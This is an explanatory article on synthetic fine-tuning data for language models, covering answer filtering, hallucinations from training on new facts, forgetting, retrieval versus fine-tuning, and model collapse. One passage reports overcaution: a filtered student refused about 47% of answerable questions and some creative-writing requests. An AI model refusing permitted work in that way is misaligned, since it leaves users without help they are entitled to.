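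Suppose the model updates only some of its weights, a rough equivalent of fine-tuning a small part of a language model, and the noise is large compared with the model's original errors. A smaller *δ* then has two opposite effects. The accepted answers are more accurate, which reduces one part of the model's error in proportion to *δ*. But there are fewer of them, so errors caused by the frozen weights average out less well, and this part grows in proportion to 1/*δ*. Ignoring constant factors, the sum is

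*δ* + *a*²/*δ*, where *a*² = (number of frozen weights) / *n*

It is smallest when *δ* = *a*, and either halving or doubling the threshold from there makes it 25% larger.

If the model updates all its weights, the second part disappears. A tighter filter then helps if the noise is large enough and enough answers pass. With too little noise, the filter mostly keeps questions that the model already answered well, and training on those barely improves it. A generator that gives nearly the same answer every time would have a similar problem, because the filter would have no better answer to select.

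The theory assumes normally distributed data, a verifier that never misjudges an error, and a model that trains on its own answers. A Llama model trained on GPT-4's question-answer pairs, filtered by a fallible judge, meets none of these conditions. So the formula can't be used to set a threshold for such a dataset, but it shows that even a perfect filter can be too strict.

Sheen and Zhou also trained a linear model on real data to estimate how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 5. The model learned from 2,048 pairs scored by people, then generated 32,000 scores, which the filter compared with human scores. Of 11 thresholds, an intermediate one gave the lowest error, even when the model updated all its weights. Noise in the human scores may explain part of this result. When every model received the same number of accepted examples, a tight threshold did best.

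So the main drawback of strict filtering, there and in FLAMES, was the loss of data. Now that generating pairs is cheap, a developer can filter strictly and then generate more to replace what was lost. The new pairs should be mostly hard ones, since otherwise the dataset won't regain its variety.

### Finding the tolerance for one task

The evidence does not support any general limit on wrong answers, such as 5% or 10%. One student model improved at mathematics after training on a set in which probably more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, while Qwen2 lost 7 points on a reading test when a fifth of its training answers were random. Developers who need a limit have to measure it on their own task.

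The experiment starts with the cleanest available set of question-answer pairs. The developer makes four copies, replacing 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the answers with wrong ones and leaving the questions unchanged. The best wrong answers are ones that the generator wrote and a reviewer rejected, because random answers are too easy to recognize as nonsense. If 3% of the answers in the starting set are already wrong, the copy with 5% planted errors has about 8% in total, and the starting set is not an error-free baseline.

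Training on each copy three times, with a different random seed each time, takes 15 runs including those on the uncorrupted set. Three is a bare minimum, given how much Llama-2 varied on the review task. The runs should use the same student and training method as the final model. Other changes to the data can matter too. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), the results of training on 1,920 examples depended heavily on how well the student could already recall the facts in them.

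People need to check the test answers, or the student model may get credit for repeating the generator's mistakes. With 1,000 test questions and accuracy around 85%, a difference of less than about 3 points between two students could be chance, although comparing their answers question by question can detect smaller differences. The tolerance is the largest share of wrong answers at which the drop in accuracy is still acceptable. Training an extra student on a corrupted copy that the real filter has cleaned shows whether the filter does more good than harm.

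An average score is not enough if the student has to recall facts. The developer should also reword the questions that have planted errors and count how often the student gives the false answer. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs includes ten about Harrowmere Hospital's heart monitor, and all ten give the wearing time as 24 hours instead of 48. That 0.1% error rate would hardly change the average score, but the student would probably tell most patients to take the monitor off a day early.

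## Can correct answers also make a model hallucinate?

A question-answer pair can be true and grounded and still contain a fact that the student model never learned. While a wrong answer can teach the student a false fact, a correct answer about something unfamiliar may teach it to state things it has no basis for, including in its answers to other questions.

Researchers had suspected for some years that training on correct answers could make a model hallucinate. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S, using question-answer pairs from the public database Wikidata. Neither this experiment nor the later ones on the same effect used pairs that GPT-4 wrote from documents, so applying their results to such datasets requires some extrapolation.

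### Sorting facts by what the student knows

Whether a fact is new depends on the student model, so Gekhman and colleagues first tested what PaLM 2-S could already answer. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four randomly chosen example questions with answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness.

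| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
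| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The team counted wrong answers as hallucinations.

The student learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes over the data, when accuracy on separate development questions was highest, it had learned few of them, and leaving them out of the training data made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. A simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

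accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the student has learned, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should reduce accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

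The student was more accurate after training only on maybe-known facts (43.6%) than after training only on highly known facts (40.5%) or unknown ones (37.5%). *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B and 1,920 examples. The student scored 57.5 when it could already recall the training facts about half the time, 53.9 when it nearly always could, and 45.5 when it never could. Even with the half-known facts, students did best when trained on only 240 examples.

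Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The student then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, which is a good trade for a hospital's help-desk program.

### How much does the student forget?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the problem as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the student answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained the student on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. The table gives results for their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

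| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, standard method | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Under the standard method, accuracy on the other known facts rose to 93% while the student learned the question format, then fell by 15 points as the student learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the data contained no unknown facts, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

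A network's attention layers move information between words. Training only those layers taught the student the format and protected its old knowledge, but the student learned almost none of the new facts. That suits a developer who only wants a certain style of answer. The approach did not carry over to two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the team had to restrict training to a single set of weights within each attention layer.

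Self-distillation let the student learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. The team trained the student for one pass on the known facts, froze a copy of it, and continued training on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = usual loss + *λ* × (distance between the student's and the frozen copy's probabilities)

The second term keeps the student's other predictions stable. With *λ* = 1, the student lost only about 2 points from the peak. A larger *λ* protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones. On the two larger models, standard training left accuracy at 85% to 86%, while self-distillation kept it at about 95%. Training only a small LoRA add-on was not an adequate substitute, because even at its best setting, accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 83.4%.

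The headline loss of 15 points applies to facts the student model knew well. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell further, by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 in the larger ones. Maybe-known facts are probably more useful to protect, since models often know specialist subjects unreliably.

The losses were smaller on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts. After standard training, the model scored 7.4 points (17 facts) below the best score of any run, but only 2.6 points (six facts) below its score before training. A training set in which half the examples are facts the model doesn't know is close to a worst case for general use, though not for a dataset about one company's private documents.

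### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The student may learn to answer even when it has no basis for an answer, since every training example rewards answering. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that the network represents in a similar way.

To distinguish between these explanations, the team made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the student model were copying a habit or running out of capacity, both kinds of name should do similar damage.

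The student learned both the name-like places and the random identifiers completely. It lost 39 points on real locations with a million name-like places, but 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The team also tested partly random names. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and finally 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

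A simplified model of memory explains why resemblance matters. Suppose each place has a vector *k*, each country has a vector *u*, and the network picks the country with the highest score. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country *y* for Milan by

*η* ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩

where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the student's current prediction. The first part measures how strongly the step favors country *y*. The second measures the overlap between the two places, and if it is near zero, Milan's scores hardly move. The student forgets that Milan is in Italy once another country's score overtakes Italy's. Facts with a narrow lead should go first, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

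This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it does not rule out the copying explanation. All the test questions were about facts the student had once learned, so the experiment could not detect whether it had become more likely to guess about facts it had never learned. Random identifiers also differ so much from place names that a habit of guessing learned on them might not spread to questions about cities.

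The wording of the questions matters too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. When all the training facts of one kind, such as the universities, were new, accuracy on that kind of fact about other people fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training data had no known facts of the same kind. Attention to the person's name fell, and the models relied more on the rest of the question.

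Similar wording did more damage than similar meaning. Reasoning tasks worded like the training task but different in meaning lost 16.6%, while tasks with the same meaning in different words lost 6.7%. A dataset has both risk factors if thousands of its questions begin "How long does a patient wear..." and every answer is new.

Dang and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When known facts made up 20% of the data and came last in training, accuracy nearly matched that of a student trained on known facts alone. Mixing the same facts in at random helped less.

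### Removing what the student cannot recall

Long answers are harder to sort than single facts because one answer may combine familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered claim by claim. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 human-written conversations.

The Recall Rewrite method uses GPT-5 mini to split each answer into claims and write five questions about every claim that requires factual knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the student model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

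The team tested the students on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 real people, places and things, and on 500 requests for short biographies. They counted a claim as a hallucination if it contradicted real-world facts. GPT-4 split the students' answers into claims, and GPT-4o mini checked them against web pages. The table also includes an older and simpler filter that removes claims to which the student assigns a low probability.

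| Test | Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| | Low-probability claims removed | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| | Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

On WildHalu, these figures imply that Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 2,460 to 1,160 but also lost about 1,900 supported ones. The simpler filter cut unsupported claims by only about 580 but lost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite is better where a false statement is dangerous, while the simpler filter is better where users mainly want information.

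Recall Rewrite also made the student refuse too often. One test mixes equal numbers of answerable questions and questions about things that do not exist. The student refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with the original data. But the reported scores imply that it also refused 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. It turned down some requests for creative writing as well.

In a more controlled comparison, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. When all the claims were known, 84.7% of the student's claims on WildHalu were supported, compared with 78.7% when half were known and 79.0% when none were. A filter that removes only some of the unknown claims may therefore achieve little, although the comparison covered only one model and one dataset.

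The refusals in that comparison are the best evidence for the copying explanation. All three students had trained on 302 refusals. The one otherwise trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one otherwise trained only on unknown claims refused four. Interference between similar names does not readily explain this gap. The second student seems instead to have learned to answer regardless of what it could recall. Interference may well explain the forgotten facts, and copying the invented ones.

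### When the documents are new to the student

Developers often make question-answer pairs from documents to teach the student model facts it lacks. Filtering out pairs with facts the student doesn't know would remove the ones they made for this purpose, and stopping training early would prevent the student from learning those facts. An alternative is to leave the facts in the documents and give the model the relevant passage when a user asks a question.

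Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on news from August to November 2023. They fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, not on question-answer pairs, and tested them on 910 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% without help, 50.4% after training on the text, and 87.5% when a search program supplied passages. Training on ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage raised the score only to 58.8%. When given passages, the fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals, so the training had made them slightly worse at using the passages.

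GPT-4 wrote the questions from the same collection that the search program used, which favors retrieval. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and Mecklenburg and colleagues also found that retrieval worked better than training on GPT-4's question-answer pairs.

A later comparison seems to reverse the result. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B scored 81.3% on events of 2024 after training on question-answer pairs, and 65.4% with retrieval. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many questions probably overlapped. The fine-tuned model also had an output layer for choosing among the options, which the retrieval model lacked. Some of its lead may come from training on the multiple-choice format, and the study does not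 show that fine-tuning is the better way to supply new facts.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for training. When student models were trained only on question-answer pairs, their scores leveled off below those of retrieval, and taking the answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one hardly helped. The researchers then mixed the pairs equally with synthetic documents that restated the source texts in many ways. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions about stories (QuaLITY), patients' records (LongHealth) and company reports (FinanceBench).

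| Test | Student | Passages supplied, no training | Training, no passages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of six cases, mostly by a few points, and combining them always worked best. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents gave more than 80% of retrieval's improvement, and that using both likewise worked better than retrieval alone.

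On QuaLITY, Han and colleagues estimate that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 142 times as much synthetic text as source text just to match retrieval, and the smallest model needed 813 times as much. They added ordinary web text to limit forgetting but did not study how much the student models forgot, so the gains may have come with the kind of losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

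The team also found that question-answer pairs about patients' records improved a student's scores on unrelated stories when combined with documents about those stories. This suggests that the pairs taught the student how to recall and use facts on any subject, while the documents supplied most of the facts. Gekhman and colleagues reached a similar view of fine-tuning from different evidence.

For most document collections, then, the developer should include the passage both in the training inputs and when the student answers questions. The student can read the 48-hour rule in the Harrowmere leaflet, so the training answer does not require it to produce a fact without a source. Becker and colleagues exempt claims already in the prompt from their filter for the same reason. Such pairs are suitable if the passage supports the answer, even if the student did not know it beforehand.

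If the aim is only to teach a tone or format, and the training pairs don't include passages, the developer can first test the student on each question and drop the pairs it never gets right. Pairs it sometimes gets right should stay. The test must be repeated for each student, since a fact missing from a small model may be present in a large one. GPT-4 probably learned many facts that a 7-billion-parameter student did not, so details GPT-4 added from memory are a likely source of facts new to the student.

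Training new facts into the student makes sense when the student has to work without a search program. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) points out that retrieval takes more storage, memory and time to answer, and that a model may connect facts better when they are in its parameters. It also found that trained students did substantially worse than models given the right passage. A developer who accepts that difference should mix documents with the question-answer pairs and end training on facts the student already knows. Developers with access to the student's parameters should also use self-distillation.

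The developer should also collect a few hundred related questions that the student answers reliably before training, and ask them again after each pass over the data. For the Harrowmere dataset, these should be about real hospitals and medical devices, because training is most likely to damage answers that involve similar names and wording. If the hospital later shortens the test to 24 hours, a system that supplies passages needs only the new leaflet, while a student that learned the old rule needs more training.

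## What happens when models train on model output for many generations?

In the experiments so far, a generator wrote the training data once and a student learned from it. But a developer could also have the fine-tuned student write question-answer pairs, train the next student on those, and repeat the process. Text from language models also spreads on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Researchers study this loop with models small enough to retrain many times. The outcome depends heavily on whether each round discards the earlier data (replace) or adds new data to it (accumulate).

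### The experiment in Nature

The best-known study is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from that text, had it write the next 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the output. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

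One experiment measured OPT-125m's perplexity on the original test text over successive generations of fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real text. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. That is a serious loss, although the models still predicted the test text much better than before any fine-tuning. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. These models made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

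Later generations produced more text that was highly predictable to the first model, but also more sequences that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled sentence about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

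Part of the narrowing may come from the method used to generate the text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual phrases had little chance of reaching the next training set even if the model had learned them.

They identify three sources of error. The main one, in their view, is that a finite sample can miss things. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks. And the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data. Each generation inherits the errors of the one before and adds its own.

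Sampling alone can remove rare cases. Suppose a model learns the exact frequency of every statement in a large dataset, then generates a new dataset of the same size, and the next model learns from that. A statement that appears once in the original data has a 37% chance of being absent from the new dataset. Once it is absent, no later generation can recover it.

| Copies in the original data | Chance that it is gone after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
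|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 0.6% |

These chances are nearly the same for any large dataset. The table describes only the effect of sampling, since a real language model might reconstruct a missing statement from related ones. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

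### The simplest case

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how variety disappears. It has a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures its spread. Take *n* samples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and fit a new curve using their average *x̄* and their observed variance:

*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, because the average was calculated from them. In symbols,

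Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)² − *n*(*x̄* − *μ*)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of *nσ*². The average *x̄* has a variance of *σ*²/*n* around *μ*, so the second term has an expected value of *σ*². Subtracting and dividing by *n* gives an expected *s*² of (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*².

If we then draw *n* samples from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and fit again, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor. After *t* rounds it is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ*σ*².

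| Samples per round | Expected variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The 37% for 100 samples is an average over many runs, and a few runs with unusually large variances pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. The fitted mean also drifts, because each fit starts from the previous fit's slightly wrong mean. After 100 rounds, it is typically off by about 0.8*σ*.

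Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which corrects the shrinkage and keeps the expected variance at *σ*² in every round, but this doesn't prevent collapse. The variance changes by a random percentage each time, and a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original. With 100 samples, the median run still loses almost two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few runs with much larger variances keep the average up. The Nature paper's theorem uses the corrected formula and proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

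*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyzes a case in which the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. After *t* rounds with *n* samples each, the expected squared error of the variance estimate is ((1 + 2/*n*)ᵗ − 1)*σ*⁴. With 100 samples per round, this error reaches 6.2*σ*⁴ after 100 rounds and keeps growing, while the chance that any given run has almost no variance left approaches 100%. The average error is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens.

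Using a larger fixed sample size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Xu and colleagues show that the error stays bounded only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the round number. Doubling the number every round would keep the squared error of an estimated mean within twice its starting value, but starting from 100 samples, it would take more than 100 billion samples by the thirtieth doubling.

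### Keeping the earlier data

Keeping the old data is a much easier remedy. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared keeping old data with replacing it by training language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.

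After each round, the team had the latest model write a new dataset as large as TinyStories. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on held-out stories from the original collection.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, old data kept | Round 4, old data discarded | Round 10, old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
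| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing with less randomness | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Every model got worse when the old data was discarded and slightly better when it was kept. The damage was greatest in the second row, where lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made the model choose likely words more often. It was several times as large as at 1.0, but keeping the original stories almost completely prevented it.

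By round 4, the models that kept the old data had four times as much text and so trained for more steps. To account for this, the team ran a version that discarded the old data but generated four times as many new stories. The 9-million-parameter model then had a loss of 2.18, better than the 2.39 without the extra stories but much worse than the 1.74 with the old data kept. The extra volume therefore explains only part of the advantage. The small improvement over round 1 may come from longer training, so it doesn't show that the generated stories taught the model anything new.

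The team also analyzed linear regression. If the old data is discarded, the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times its value after the first. If the data accumulates, the multiplier is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²

and this sum never exceeds *π*²/6, or about 1.64. The batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its random errors shift the fitted weights by only 1/*i* as much, and the squared error falls with 1/*i*². After 100 rounds the error is 100 times the original if the data is replaced and 1.63 times if it accumulates. Replacing the data but generating *i* times as much in round *i* gives a multiplier of 5.2, which continues to grow slowly.

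The normal distribution behaves the same way. Suppose the first 100 real samples stay in the pool and every round adds 100 generated ones. By the hundredth fit, only 1% of the pool is real, but the expected variance levels off at about 98.4% of its true value. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that with *n* original real samples, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of its true value, however many rounds follow and however many samples each one adds. For 100 real samples, that lower bound is 98%.

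Accumulation preserves what the original data contained but adds no knowledge. By the hundredth fit, the pool has 10,000 samples, but its mean is only about as accurate as the mean of 61 real samples, which makes it less accurate than the mean of the first 100 samples alone.

Accumulation was also less effective on images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of celebrities' faces. When they discarded the old images, the generators eventually produced nearly identical faces. Keeping the old images greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. In that case, the generated faces still varied in major ways, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that had them.

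### How much new real data is enough?

In practice, new human-made data also enters the pool, usually mixed with generated data that isn't labeled as such. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case, again with normal distributions. Each round adds a batch drawn partly from the true distribution and partly from the latest fitted curve. The next fit uses all the data collected so far and treats all samples alike.

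They found an exact condition for success. For each round, take the new real samples as a share of the whole pool, then add these shares over all rounds. The fitted curve converges to the true one if this total grows without limit, and fails to converge if the total is finite:

Σ (1 − *α*ₜ) *b*ₜ / *N*ₜ₊₁ = ∞

Here *α*ₜ is the expected fraction of generated data in the batch added in round *t*, *b*ₜ is the size of that batch, and *N*ₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after the batch is added.

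Suppose every batch is the same size and 5% of each is real data. In round *t*, the new batch makes up roughly 1/*t* of the pool, so its real data makes up about 0.05/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does 0.05 times that sum. The curve therefore converges, as it would if any other fixed percentage above zero were real.

The curve can still converge if the real share falls toward zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. A share of about 1/ln *t* meets this condition, falling from about 22% in round 100 to 7% in round one million. A share of 1/√*t* falls too fast, from 10% to 0.1% over the same rounds. If no new real data arrives, the total is zero and the curve never converges, but its error stays bounded because the first real samples are still in the pool.

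Convergence can be too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the pool roughly halves the squared error of the mean, as it would with purely real data. When more than half is generated, the squared error falls in proportion to *N*^(−2(1−*α*)), where *N* is the size of the pool and *α* is the generated fraction of each batch. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is.

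Identifying the real samples would avoid most of this loss of accuracy. If 90% of a pool of one million samples is generated, the pool still contains about 100,000 real ones, but the fitted mean is only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. With a perfect detector, the mean could be fitted to all 100,000. Reliable detectors for generated text do not exist, so keeping records of where data came from is more practical than trying to sort it later.

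Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Every version that received new real pictures became better than it was after its first round, but versions trained on a larger share of generated pictures improved more slowly. When that share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might fix this. Another possible explanation is that neural networks make errors that cannot arise when a normal distribution is fitted to normally distributed data.

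### Is one data point enough?

Some press coverage in 2026 was more optimistic. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding a single human-made data point could prevent collapse, even if all the other data came from AI. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* described the remedy as "a simple fix". Both articles covered a paper by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi that Physical Review Letters published on May 14. An earlier version is *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

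The paper covers exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes many textbook distributions. A biased coin is one of the simplest. Suppose you estimate its chance of heads from 100 flips, simulate 100 more flips using that estimate, estimate again from those, and keep repeating. Eventually all 100 flips come out the same, and after that the estimate can't change. If the first estimate is 60% heads, the process has a 60% chance of ending with only heads and a 40% chance of ending with only tails.

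An outside data point can prevent this because it stops the process from getting permanently stuck. The paper's "a single data point" means one outside point added in every round. One real example in the first round would not be enough, since the next round would discard it.

A model that avoids collapse can still be quite inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for how much the model's parameters vary in the long run. In their example, which uses a Poisson distribution for counts, adding one outside data point per round makes the estimated average about as accurate as an estimate from two real counts. If the true average is 5, the estimate is typically off by about 1.6. Neither more rounds nor more generated data improves it.

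According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single outside point prevents collapse "in all cases". The preprint makes a more careful claim, that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. It also considers regularization, which pulls a model's parameters toward preferred values and prevents collapse in some models. With regularization alone, however, the Poisson estimate still goes to zero. When regularization does prevent collapse, the model's output increasingly reflects the preferred values.

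The two theories differ because Jangjoo and colleagues discard the earlier data, while Turgeman and Tirer keep it. Suppose each round has 99 generated samples and one real one. If the old data is discarded, the error settles at about the level expected from two real samples. If the old data is kept, the error eventually goes to zero, but halving it takes 10¹⁵ times as much data. Neither result would reassure a developer who can run only a few rounds.

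The researchers know that their models are far simpler than a chatbot. King's College London mentions similar results for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and plans for tests on larger ones. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, also notes that the models differ from realistic networks. The researchers' paper usefully explains why some outside information matters, but it doesn't show how to train a language model.

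### What counts as collapse, and how soon?

Researchers also disagree because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as error on real data that rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four define it as output that loses its variety, loses or blends whole categories, loses rare cases, or includes things the original data would never contain. The eighth defines it as a change in how quickly a model improves as its training data grows.

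Even the normal distribution gives different answers under different definitions.

| Definition | Old data discarded, dividing by *n* | Old data discarded, dividing by *n* − 1 | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | No | Yes | No |
| The error is higher than with the real data alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The variance goes to zero | Yes | Yes | No |

In the middle column, the variance goes to zero and the error grows without limit. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out about the Nature paper's theorem, the error grows because the mean wanders ever farther from its true value, not because the variance shrinks.

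They also dispute the language-model result. In the 2023 preprint of the Nature paper, perplexity first rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The error therefore did not grow without limit, and the output had become more typical of the original data in one respect. The preprint still called this collapse because some of the text was unlike anything the first model would write. The criticism of the terminology is fair, but a 50% rise in perplexity would still be a problem for a developer.

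The sampling process that makes rare statements disappear eventually produces a dataset in which every entry is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues put the expected number of rounds before this happens at roughly the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. They estimate that the world has about a quadrillion tokens of public text, and conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

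The entropy factor can't be right in general. Each sample in this process copies one from the round before, and by a standard result in population genetics, all *D* samples are expected to descend from a single one within about 2*D* rounds, however varied the original data was. Total collapse would still take an enormous number of rounds, because 2*D* is so large. But focusing on total collapse misses the losses that start in the first round. A statement that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing in that round, whether the dataset has a thousand entries or a quadrillion.

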